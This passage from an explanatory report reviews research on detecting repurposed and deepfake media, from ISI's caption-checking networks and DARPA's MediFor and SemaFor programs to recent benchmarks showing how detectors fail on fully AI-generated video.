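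The network initially received 4,096 numbers for the picture, 300 for the text and 2 for the location. Converting each to 300 numbers, which required extra layers, made the largest difference, raising the AUC on the development data from 70% to 86%. Simply adding the retrieved package had raised it from 64% to 65%. The researchers suspected that the picture had been outweighing the location.

On the test set, the finished system compared with other methods as follows.

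| Method | AUC with picture and text | AUC with location added |
|---|---|---|
| ISI's 2017 method | 60% | 65% |
| Overlap between separate searches | not tested | 71% |
| Standard statistical embedding and classifier | not tested | 81% |
| ISI's 2018 system | 81% | 88% |

The improvement of up to 23 points given in the paper's abstract is over the group's own earlier method, which was designed for pictures and text and did not look up related packages. The gain over the strongest baseline was 7 points.

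The dataset was also easier to work with than material from the internet, because it was built so that the reference collection contained related genuine material, which may not exist for a photograph of an obscure event. Reference material may also be incomplete. When the retrieved packages lacked a location, the AUC fell from 88% to 63%, although training on some incomplete packages raised it to 82%.

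Sabir and colleagues thought people were unlikely to see through the false captions, but did not test this on anyone. Some of the captions are odd. One places a convent in Oregon in 1555, and a reader who knows there were none there at the time might well be suspicious. Another advertises the "28th Environment Agency Convention" in Minnesota, though the original caption was about a car club.

### Better false labels and more evidence

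Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *AIRD*, made the same criticism of MEIR, that random swaps are not very deceptive. A real forger would look for a plausible lie, such as naming a person who resembles the one in the photograph. They therefore trained two networks against each other. The counterfeiter searches the reference collection for similar pictures with different labels and chooses the label most likely to fool the detector. The detector searches the same collection for evidence. In simplified form, their training objective is

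$$\max_D \min_C\ \mathbb{E}[\log D(i,m)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(i,C(i,m)))]$$

where $D(i,m)$ is the detector's estimate that picture $i$ belongs with label $m$, and $C(i,m)$ is the counterfeiter's false label. The detector gains by accepting true labels and rejecting false ones, while the counterfeiter gains when the detector accepts its choice. The detector also trained on random labels and on the label of the closest lookalike.

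This removes the need for a ready-made collection of false labels. But Jaiswal and colleagues tested it only on the identities of landmarks, people and painters, because writing convincing captions automatically was still an open research problem in 2019. Captions can also be false in ways that no single label captures, such as calling a peaceful crowd violent.

Another weakness of the 2018 system was that it relied on a single retrieved package. In *MEG*, Sabir, Jaiswal and colleagues (2020) used several, comparing each with the questioned package and combining the results in a network that ignores their order. They reported up to 25% less error than earlier methods. In one experiment, they trained the network with two retrieved packages and tested it with five. The three extra packages neither improved nor worsened its AUC, which stayed at 91%, while the AUC of a version that read the packages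 in sequence fell from 90% to 85%.

### Why DARPA turned to errors of meaning

DARPA made semantic integrity, one of MediFor's three levels, the center of the successor program, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which began in 2020 and covered text and audio as well as images and video. DARPA's *SemaFor* program page explains why. Many detectors rely on statistical fingerprints, which a forger can often disguise with a little more data, computing power or programming effort. Programs that generate media from statistical patterns also make mistakes of meaning, such as giving a face two different earrings. A forger has to get every such detail right, because a defender needs to find only one or a few mistakes.

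Turek's briefing *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019) illustrates this with an invented news story about a "vast, violent group" protesting at the US Capitol on a rainy day. In the accompanying audio, a speaker welcomes people on "this beautiful spring day" and the crowd cheers. The recording is consistent with the story's claim that there was a protest, but not with its claim that the protest was violent. SemaFor was also meant to check whether a story came from its supposed source (attribution) and whether someone had falsified it maliciously (characterization). The supposed author of the Capitol story, for example, normally writes about technology.

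Genuine news also contains mistakes, which reduces the defenders' advantage. Reporters get dates wrong and editors use old photographs. If a system runs 20 independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, and flags a story when any check fails, it will wrongly flag about 18% of genuine stories. The software can also misread a picture and create a contradiction that isn't there. In his briefing, Turek asked applicants to deal with this problem. The defenders' advantage also depends on how good the generators are. When DARPA (2021) announced the research teams, Turek said it was "currently" very difficult for a generator to get all the semantics right.

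The program set these targets for detecting manipulated media. The last column shows what those targets would mean if 1% of the items were fake.

| Phase | Length | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 18 months | 85% | 8% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 12 months | 90% | 5% | 15.4% |

Even a system that met the final target would give an analyst more than five false alarms for every fake it caught. That rate may be acceptable for choosing what a person should examine next, which was one of SemaFor's purposes, but not for removing posts automatically. The first target equaled the briefing's baseline for images, 80% detection at a 10% false alarm rate, but the teams had to reach it on news stories that mixed several media, and later on whole collections of stories and technical documents.

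### ISI's documented link to SemaFor

In a slide from his 2019 briefing, Turek credited "USC/ISI, Univ. Naples" with MediFor's state of the art in image and video detection, and illustrated it with a network that finds noise fingerprints and marks manipulated areas. The slide's title describes the state of the art as statistically based, narrow, or both. DARPA thus presented this work both as the best available and as an example of why it wanted a new program.

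Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley led the four SemaFor detection teams that DARPA named in March 2021. ISI was not among the leaders or the organizations named for evaluation, system integration and threat modeling. The full list of investigators on Purdue's *DISCOVER* project page includes Giovanni Poggi and Luisa Verdoliva of ISI's former partner in Naples, but nobody from ISI. SRI's *Is it real or manipulated?* lists the universities of Maryland, Washington and Buffalo as its partners. ISI could still have had a smaller role on the Kitware or Berkeley team.

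The clearest connection to SemaFor is the subject matter. ISI was comparing photographs with captions and outside evidence before SemaFor began, and the full title of the 2020 *MEG* paper contains the words "semantic forensics". This overlap is not evidence that SemaFor funded the work. The 2018 captioning paper acknowledges a DARPA agreement without naming a program, but image repurposing was part of DiSPARITY, so MediFor probably funded it.

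Some MediFor work carried over into SemaFor. DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog*, a list of SemaFor tools last updated in March 2024, includes a splicing detector first developed for MediFor. The catalog lists no developer for the detector, and none of the contacts given for other tools is at ISI.

### The handover in 2025

SemaFor ended in September 2024. In March 2025, DARPA signed a cooperative research agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). The institute agreed to continue research on detecting AI-generated media, tracing its source and assessing its purpose. It also took over AI FORCE, an open competition that DARPA started under SemaFor, and will award research grants to participants at academic conferences.

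Models in AI FORCE must distinguish fully AI-generated images from authentic ones, and photographs edited by other means count as authentic. A genuine photograph of a Mexican convent would therefore count as authentic even with a false caption. A photograph with a pasted face, which ManTra-Net was built to detect, might also count as authentic.

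## How detection fares as forgeries improve

### Limits the researchers acknowledged

In The Conversation in August 2019, AbdAlmageed called deepfake detection "an arms race" in which forgers and researchers would both keep improving. He limited the 96% figure to FaceForensics++ and wrote that researchers could not contain the effects of deepfakes on society by themselves. He thought social networks should develop software and policies to slow all types of misinformation, including videos that show a person's whole body moving in ways it never could. ISI's two video detectors examine only the face, so they would have been little help with whole-body fakes.

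DARPA's Matt Turek similarly said at a forum covered by GovCIO Media that technical tools "don't solve the entirety of the problem," and he also called for new policies and a suitably skeptical public. He compared the tools to spam filters, which are useful despite their mistakes because losing an occasional email usually does little harm. Wrongly labeling a genuine video of a crime as fake could do much more harm.

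### Why detectors go out of date

A detector learns whatever separates the fakes in its training data from the genuine items. That may be the trace of a particular forgery tool or something unrelated to forgery. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives the example of GenImage, a test collection with millions of images. Later analysis showed that differences in compression and resolution had distorted its results, so a detector could score well partly by recognizing those differences.

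According to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), even a detector that has learned real forgery traces works only if the generator leaves a detectable signal and that signal survives uploading and sharing. Better generators are leaving less signal to detect, and the processing that files go through online degrades what remains.

The 2019 ISI detector relied on a narrow version of the first assumption, that forgery tools alter one frame at a time and so make a face flicker. Text-to-video generators, which produce a clip from a written description, usually start with random noise for the whole clip and refine all the frames together over many steps, passing information between frames at each step. Because they learn from real clips, they learn how a jaw moves as well as how it looks. They also don't put a new face on an existing head, so there is no seam between the two.

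Generated clips still contain errors that appear over time, such as an object changing shape or a hand merging with something it touches. But a detector that has learned to recognize the flicker in face swaps may not recognize these errors, and many occur outside the face, in the part of the picture that ISI's detectors crop out.

### False alarms at the scale of a platform

In May 2022, AbdAlmageed told the website Lifewire that the flow of information on social networks "is massive and cannot be handled manually", according to VIMAL's *Media Coverage* page. In USC's 2019 press release, Blumenthal had written that ISI's tool had the potential to detect fakes across millions of social media profiles in near real time.

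The 2020 detector's result on Celeb-DF shows how hard that would be. Masi and colleagues caught 39.70% of the fakes at a 10% false alarm rate. The share of flagged videos that are really fake also depends on how common fakes are:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of videos that are fake, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 of a million uploaded videos are fake. The detector catches 397 of them but also flags 99,900 of the 999,000 genuine videos, so only about one flagged video in 250 is fake.

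For half the flagged videos to be fake at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04%. The Celeb-DF test has too few genuine videos to measure a rate that low. With 178 of them, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.56%.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumption that one video in 1,000 is fake. Hany Farid, who worked on the detector for individual politicians, estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. If half of the million videos were fake, about 80% of the flags would be correct, but the detector would still miss 301,500 fakes.

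The false alarm rate may also be higher in use than in testing. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) describes a test of image detectors on genuine smartphone photographs. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that its rates of missed fakes and false alarms were equal on a reference collection. When that collection contained older fakes, several detectors wrongly flagged at most 11% of the phone photographs. With modern fakes, those same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. These figures may not hold for video, but the 2020 detector's thresholds also did not transfer well to the Deepfake Detection Challenge clips.

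### Tests on fakes that people had shared

TrueMedia.org was a nonprofit that ran a free service for checking suspicious media and listed AbdAlmageed, by then at Clemson, on its scientific advisory board. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that came out of the service, built from material that users of the service and of social media had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. AbdAlmageed did not co-author it. The benchmark contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

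The researchers ran three publicly available video detectors on it without retraining them and compared the results with the detectors' scores on the datasets used in their original papers.

| Detector | AUC on original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 96% | 63% |
| FTCN | 87% | 50% |
| StyleFlow | 95% | 51% |

FTCN, from the 2021 paper on temporal coherence, is especially relevant to ISI's work. It was designed to learn inconsistencies between frames rather than marks within them. It did no better than guessing on the 2024 material.

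Some failures had identifiable causes. GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by refining noise. Accuracy was also 31% lower on videos where only some faces were fake. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that a forgery lasts for the whole video and affects the face, as in their training datasets.

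People often submitted videos because they could not judge them, so the benchmark is probably harder than a random sample of fakes online. The labels are also imperfect. Seven people assigned them by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for visible flaws. When the team's lead rechecked 243 videos, the lead's label differed from the original on 6.6%. Chandra and colleagues inferred from such figures that human analysts are at least 90% accurate, but two analysts who follow the same procedure can agree and both be wrong.

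Commercial products did better. The best of six video models reached 78% accuracy and an AUC of 79%. The companies did not see the test data beforehand. Chandra and colleagues could not name the best model because of their contracts.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, named the products they tested. Their collection has 232 images and 173 videos, nearly all political, that people shared on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Twelve academic detectors had video AUCs between 54.7% and 73.7%. XceptionNet, the baseline in ISI's papers, scored 60.1% even though it was trained on a newer dataset than FaceForensics++.

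Three detectors from DARPA's SemaFor program scored between 50.6% and 66.0% on the videos, and one of them classified every fake as genuine. The comparison is somewhat unfair because some of the detectors were built for particular kinds of generated image. Lin and colleagues also suggest that nobody had updated them after the program ended.

The results for commercial detectors show how much their errors depend on the threshold for labeling a video fake. The published percentages for Hive Moderation and AI or Not are consistent with a test set of 141 fake and 32 genuine videos. If so, Hive Moderation missed 93 fakes and wrongly flagged 3 genuine videos, while AI or Not missed 24 fakes and wrongly flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos. Labeling every video fake would have been correct 81.5% of the time, more often than either product was.

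OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 had the highest video AUC, 85.3%. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models like it benefit from looking up current information online. If so, a model might recognize a famous fake from a published fact-check, which would not help with a video that nobody had checked yet.

Detectors have also done poorly on still images. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 fakes with recent tools, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%.

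### Tests on fully generated clips

Collections of shared fakes mix many forgery methods, often unknown ones, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a detector to fail. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *DF26*. They had a language model describe the scene in each of 271 genuine five-second clips of one person speaking, then gave the descriptions to seven video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. For the three open-source generators, they also made versions that started from the first frame of the genuine clip. This produced 2,420 fakes.

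They then tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++. The table shows AUCs for three of them. Celeb-DF++ contains altered and animated faces, while Veo and Wan 2.2 generated their clips from text alone.

| Detector | Celeb-DF++ | All of DF26 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG, reads frames in sequence | 94.3% | 49.8% | 29.6% | 58.4% |
| PwTF-DVD, reads frames in sequence | 92.3% | 63.1% | 26.7% | 92.9% |
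| GenD-PE, reads single frames | 89.9% | 69.7% | 76.6% | 58.6% |

The two detectors that analyze sequences of frames were the best of the nine on Celeb-DF++, but they lost that advantage on DF26. PwTF-DVD did very well on Wan 2.2, which suggests that changes over time can still reveal a generated clip. On Veo 3.1, however, its AUC was far below 50%, meaning it usually scored genuine clips as more suspicious than fakes. This may be because it had learned to associate forgery with faults that are now more common in ordinary web video than in Veo's output.

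GenD-PE had the highest overall AUC of the nine detectors. Two of its developers also worked on DF26, but they tested GenD-PE by the same procedure as the others.

DF26 is a demanding test for these detectors because their training data, FaceForensics++, contains altered faces but no fully generated scenes. Neither ISI detector was tested on DF26 or in the studies by Chandra and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. Their performance on current fakes is therefore unknown, though the results of newer detectors trained on the same data give little reason to expect it to be good.

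People also struggled with DF26. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognized 76.0% of its genuine clips but only 52.6% of its fakes. They recognized just 25.2% of one set of fakes made with the generator LTX 2.3. They called genuine clips fake almost as often, 24.0% of the time, so they probably could not tell these fakes from genuine clips. PwTF-DVD and GenD-PE had AUCs of about 80% on the same set, so a detector can still find traces that people cannot, even when it is far from reliable.

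### Newer detectors and fresh training data

One response to fully generated video is to examine the whole picture. *Towards a Universal Synthetic Video Detector* (Kundu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes UNITE, a system that does this and needs no face in the video. A large image network, pretrained on three billion examples, first turns each of 64 frames into features. A second network, a transformer, then compares features across the frames. Its 12 attention heads each learn which areas to give more weight.

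With ordinary training, the heads all concentrated on the face. Kundu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for heads that concentrate on similar things:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{between}} = \sum_{k\neq l}\max\big(0,\ 0.5-\|C_k-C_l\|\big)$$

Here $C_k$ is a running average of what head $k$ picks out. If two heads' averages are 0.2 apart, their term is 0.3, and it falls to zero once the averages are at least 0.5 apart. The outer radius in ISI's 2020 loss works the same way.

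The researchers trained UNITE on FaceForensics++ and on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which are synthetic but not AI-generated. They tested it on DeMamba, a collection of fully generated clips absent from its training data. Adding the game scenes to the training data raised accuracy from 61.5% to 87.1%, but only when combined with the new penalty. UNITE also correctly classified eight of ten videos in a *New York Times* quiz, where labeling every video fake would have scored six.

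UNITE became more accurate as it received more frames, up to the full 64. Kundu and colleagues attribute this to detecting inconsistencies over time, which would support ISI's original idea of reading frames in sequence. But more frames also give a detector more chances to find a flaw in a single frame. DeMamba's clips come from older generators, such as the first version of OpenAI's Sora, and Shykula and colleagues did not test UNITE, so it is unclear how well UNITE would do on Veo 3.1 or Kling 3.0.

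Another response returns to modeling individuals, as Agarwal and colleagues did in 2019. The system in *ExposeAnyone* (2026) learns how a particular person's facial expressions go with their speech. It averaged an AUC of 94.44% on Sora 2 videos of three public figures, while earlier detectors failed on them. This was a small test, and the system, like the 2019 method, needs genuine footage of the person it protects.

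The most direct response is to retrain existing detectors on new fakes. Chandra and colleagues retrained GenConViT on 60% of their material and tested it on the rest. Its AUC rose from 63% to 82%, and its accuracy reached 75%, close to that of the best commercial product. But all the material came from the same year, so the experiment did not test the retrained detector on the next year's fakes.

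Shykula and colleagues tested whether retraining a detector on one generator helps it detect fakes from others. Each time, they retrained GenD-PE on only 71 fake official statements from a single open-source generator, then tested it on other kinds of scene. The table shows AUCs for the four commercial generators, and the average across these and the open-source generators.

| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Average |
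|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 69.9% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 50.6% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 72.3% |

Training on HunyuanVideo clips greatly improved detection of Grok and Veo clips, so outdated training data caused much of the original failure. But it did not help with Kling, and training on LTX clips made average detection worse. A developer who retrains on today's generators cannot know in advance which future generators' clips the detector will catch. Forgers can also try to defeat detectors, and Chandra and colleagues restrict access to their dataset partly for that reason.

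TrueMedia's service has since moved to Georgetown University. According to TrueMedia's *Tools* page in 2026, video checking was still "to come" and a person checked every decision a model made.

### The fake video of Ukraine's president

The USC Information Sciences Institute, in its introduction to the interview *Wael Abd-Almageed: The Deepfake Detective*, credits his team's tools with exposing an altered video of the Ukrainian president as fake after it started to spread. The introduction includes no date, tool name or score. It probably refers to the well-known video of March 16, 2022, in which Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender to Russia.

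Others exposed that video almost immediately. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) appeared the same day. 13News Now reported that Zelenskyy dismissed the video as a "childish provocation". Its fact-checkers used InVID, a video forensics tool, and TinEye, a search engine for finding earlier copies of a picture, to confirm that the video was fake. They did not list ISI or AbdAlmageed among their sources.

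AbdAlmageed commented publicly on the video, and FBC News quoted him warning that once the line between fact and fiction erodes, "truth itself will not exist". VIMAL's list of press coverage includes that quotation but does not mention a test of the video. In the University of Virginia's *Q&A* about the hoax, the law professor Danielle Citron cited a tweet in which AbdAlmageed said the problem was that computer scientists do not get enough time to authenticate or debunk videos.

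His group may well have run its detectors on the video and found it fake, but no published result supports ISI's statement. Detecting this video would also have been weak evidence of how the tools handle good forgeries. The journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh ranked it "among the worst of all time" in a post reproduced by Fortune (2022).
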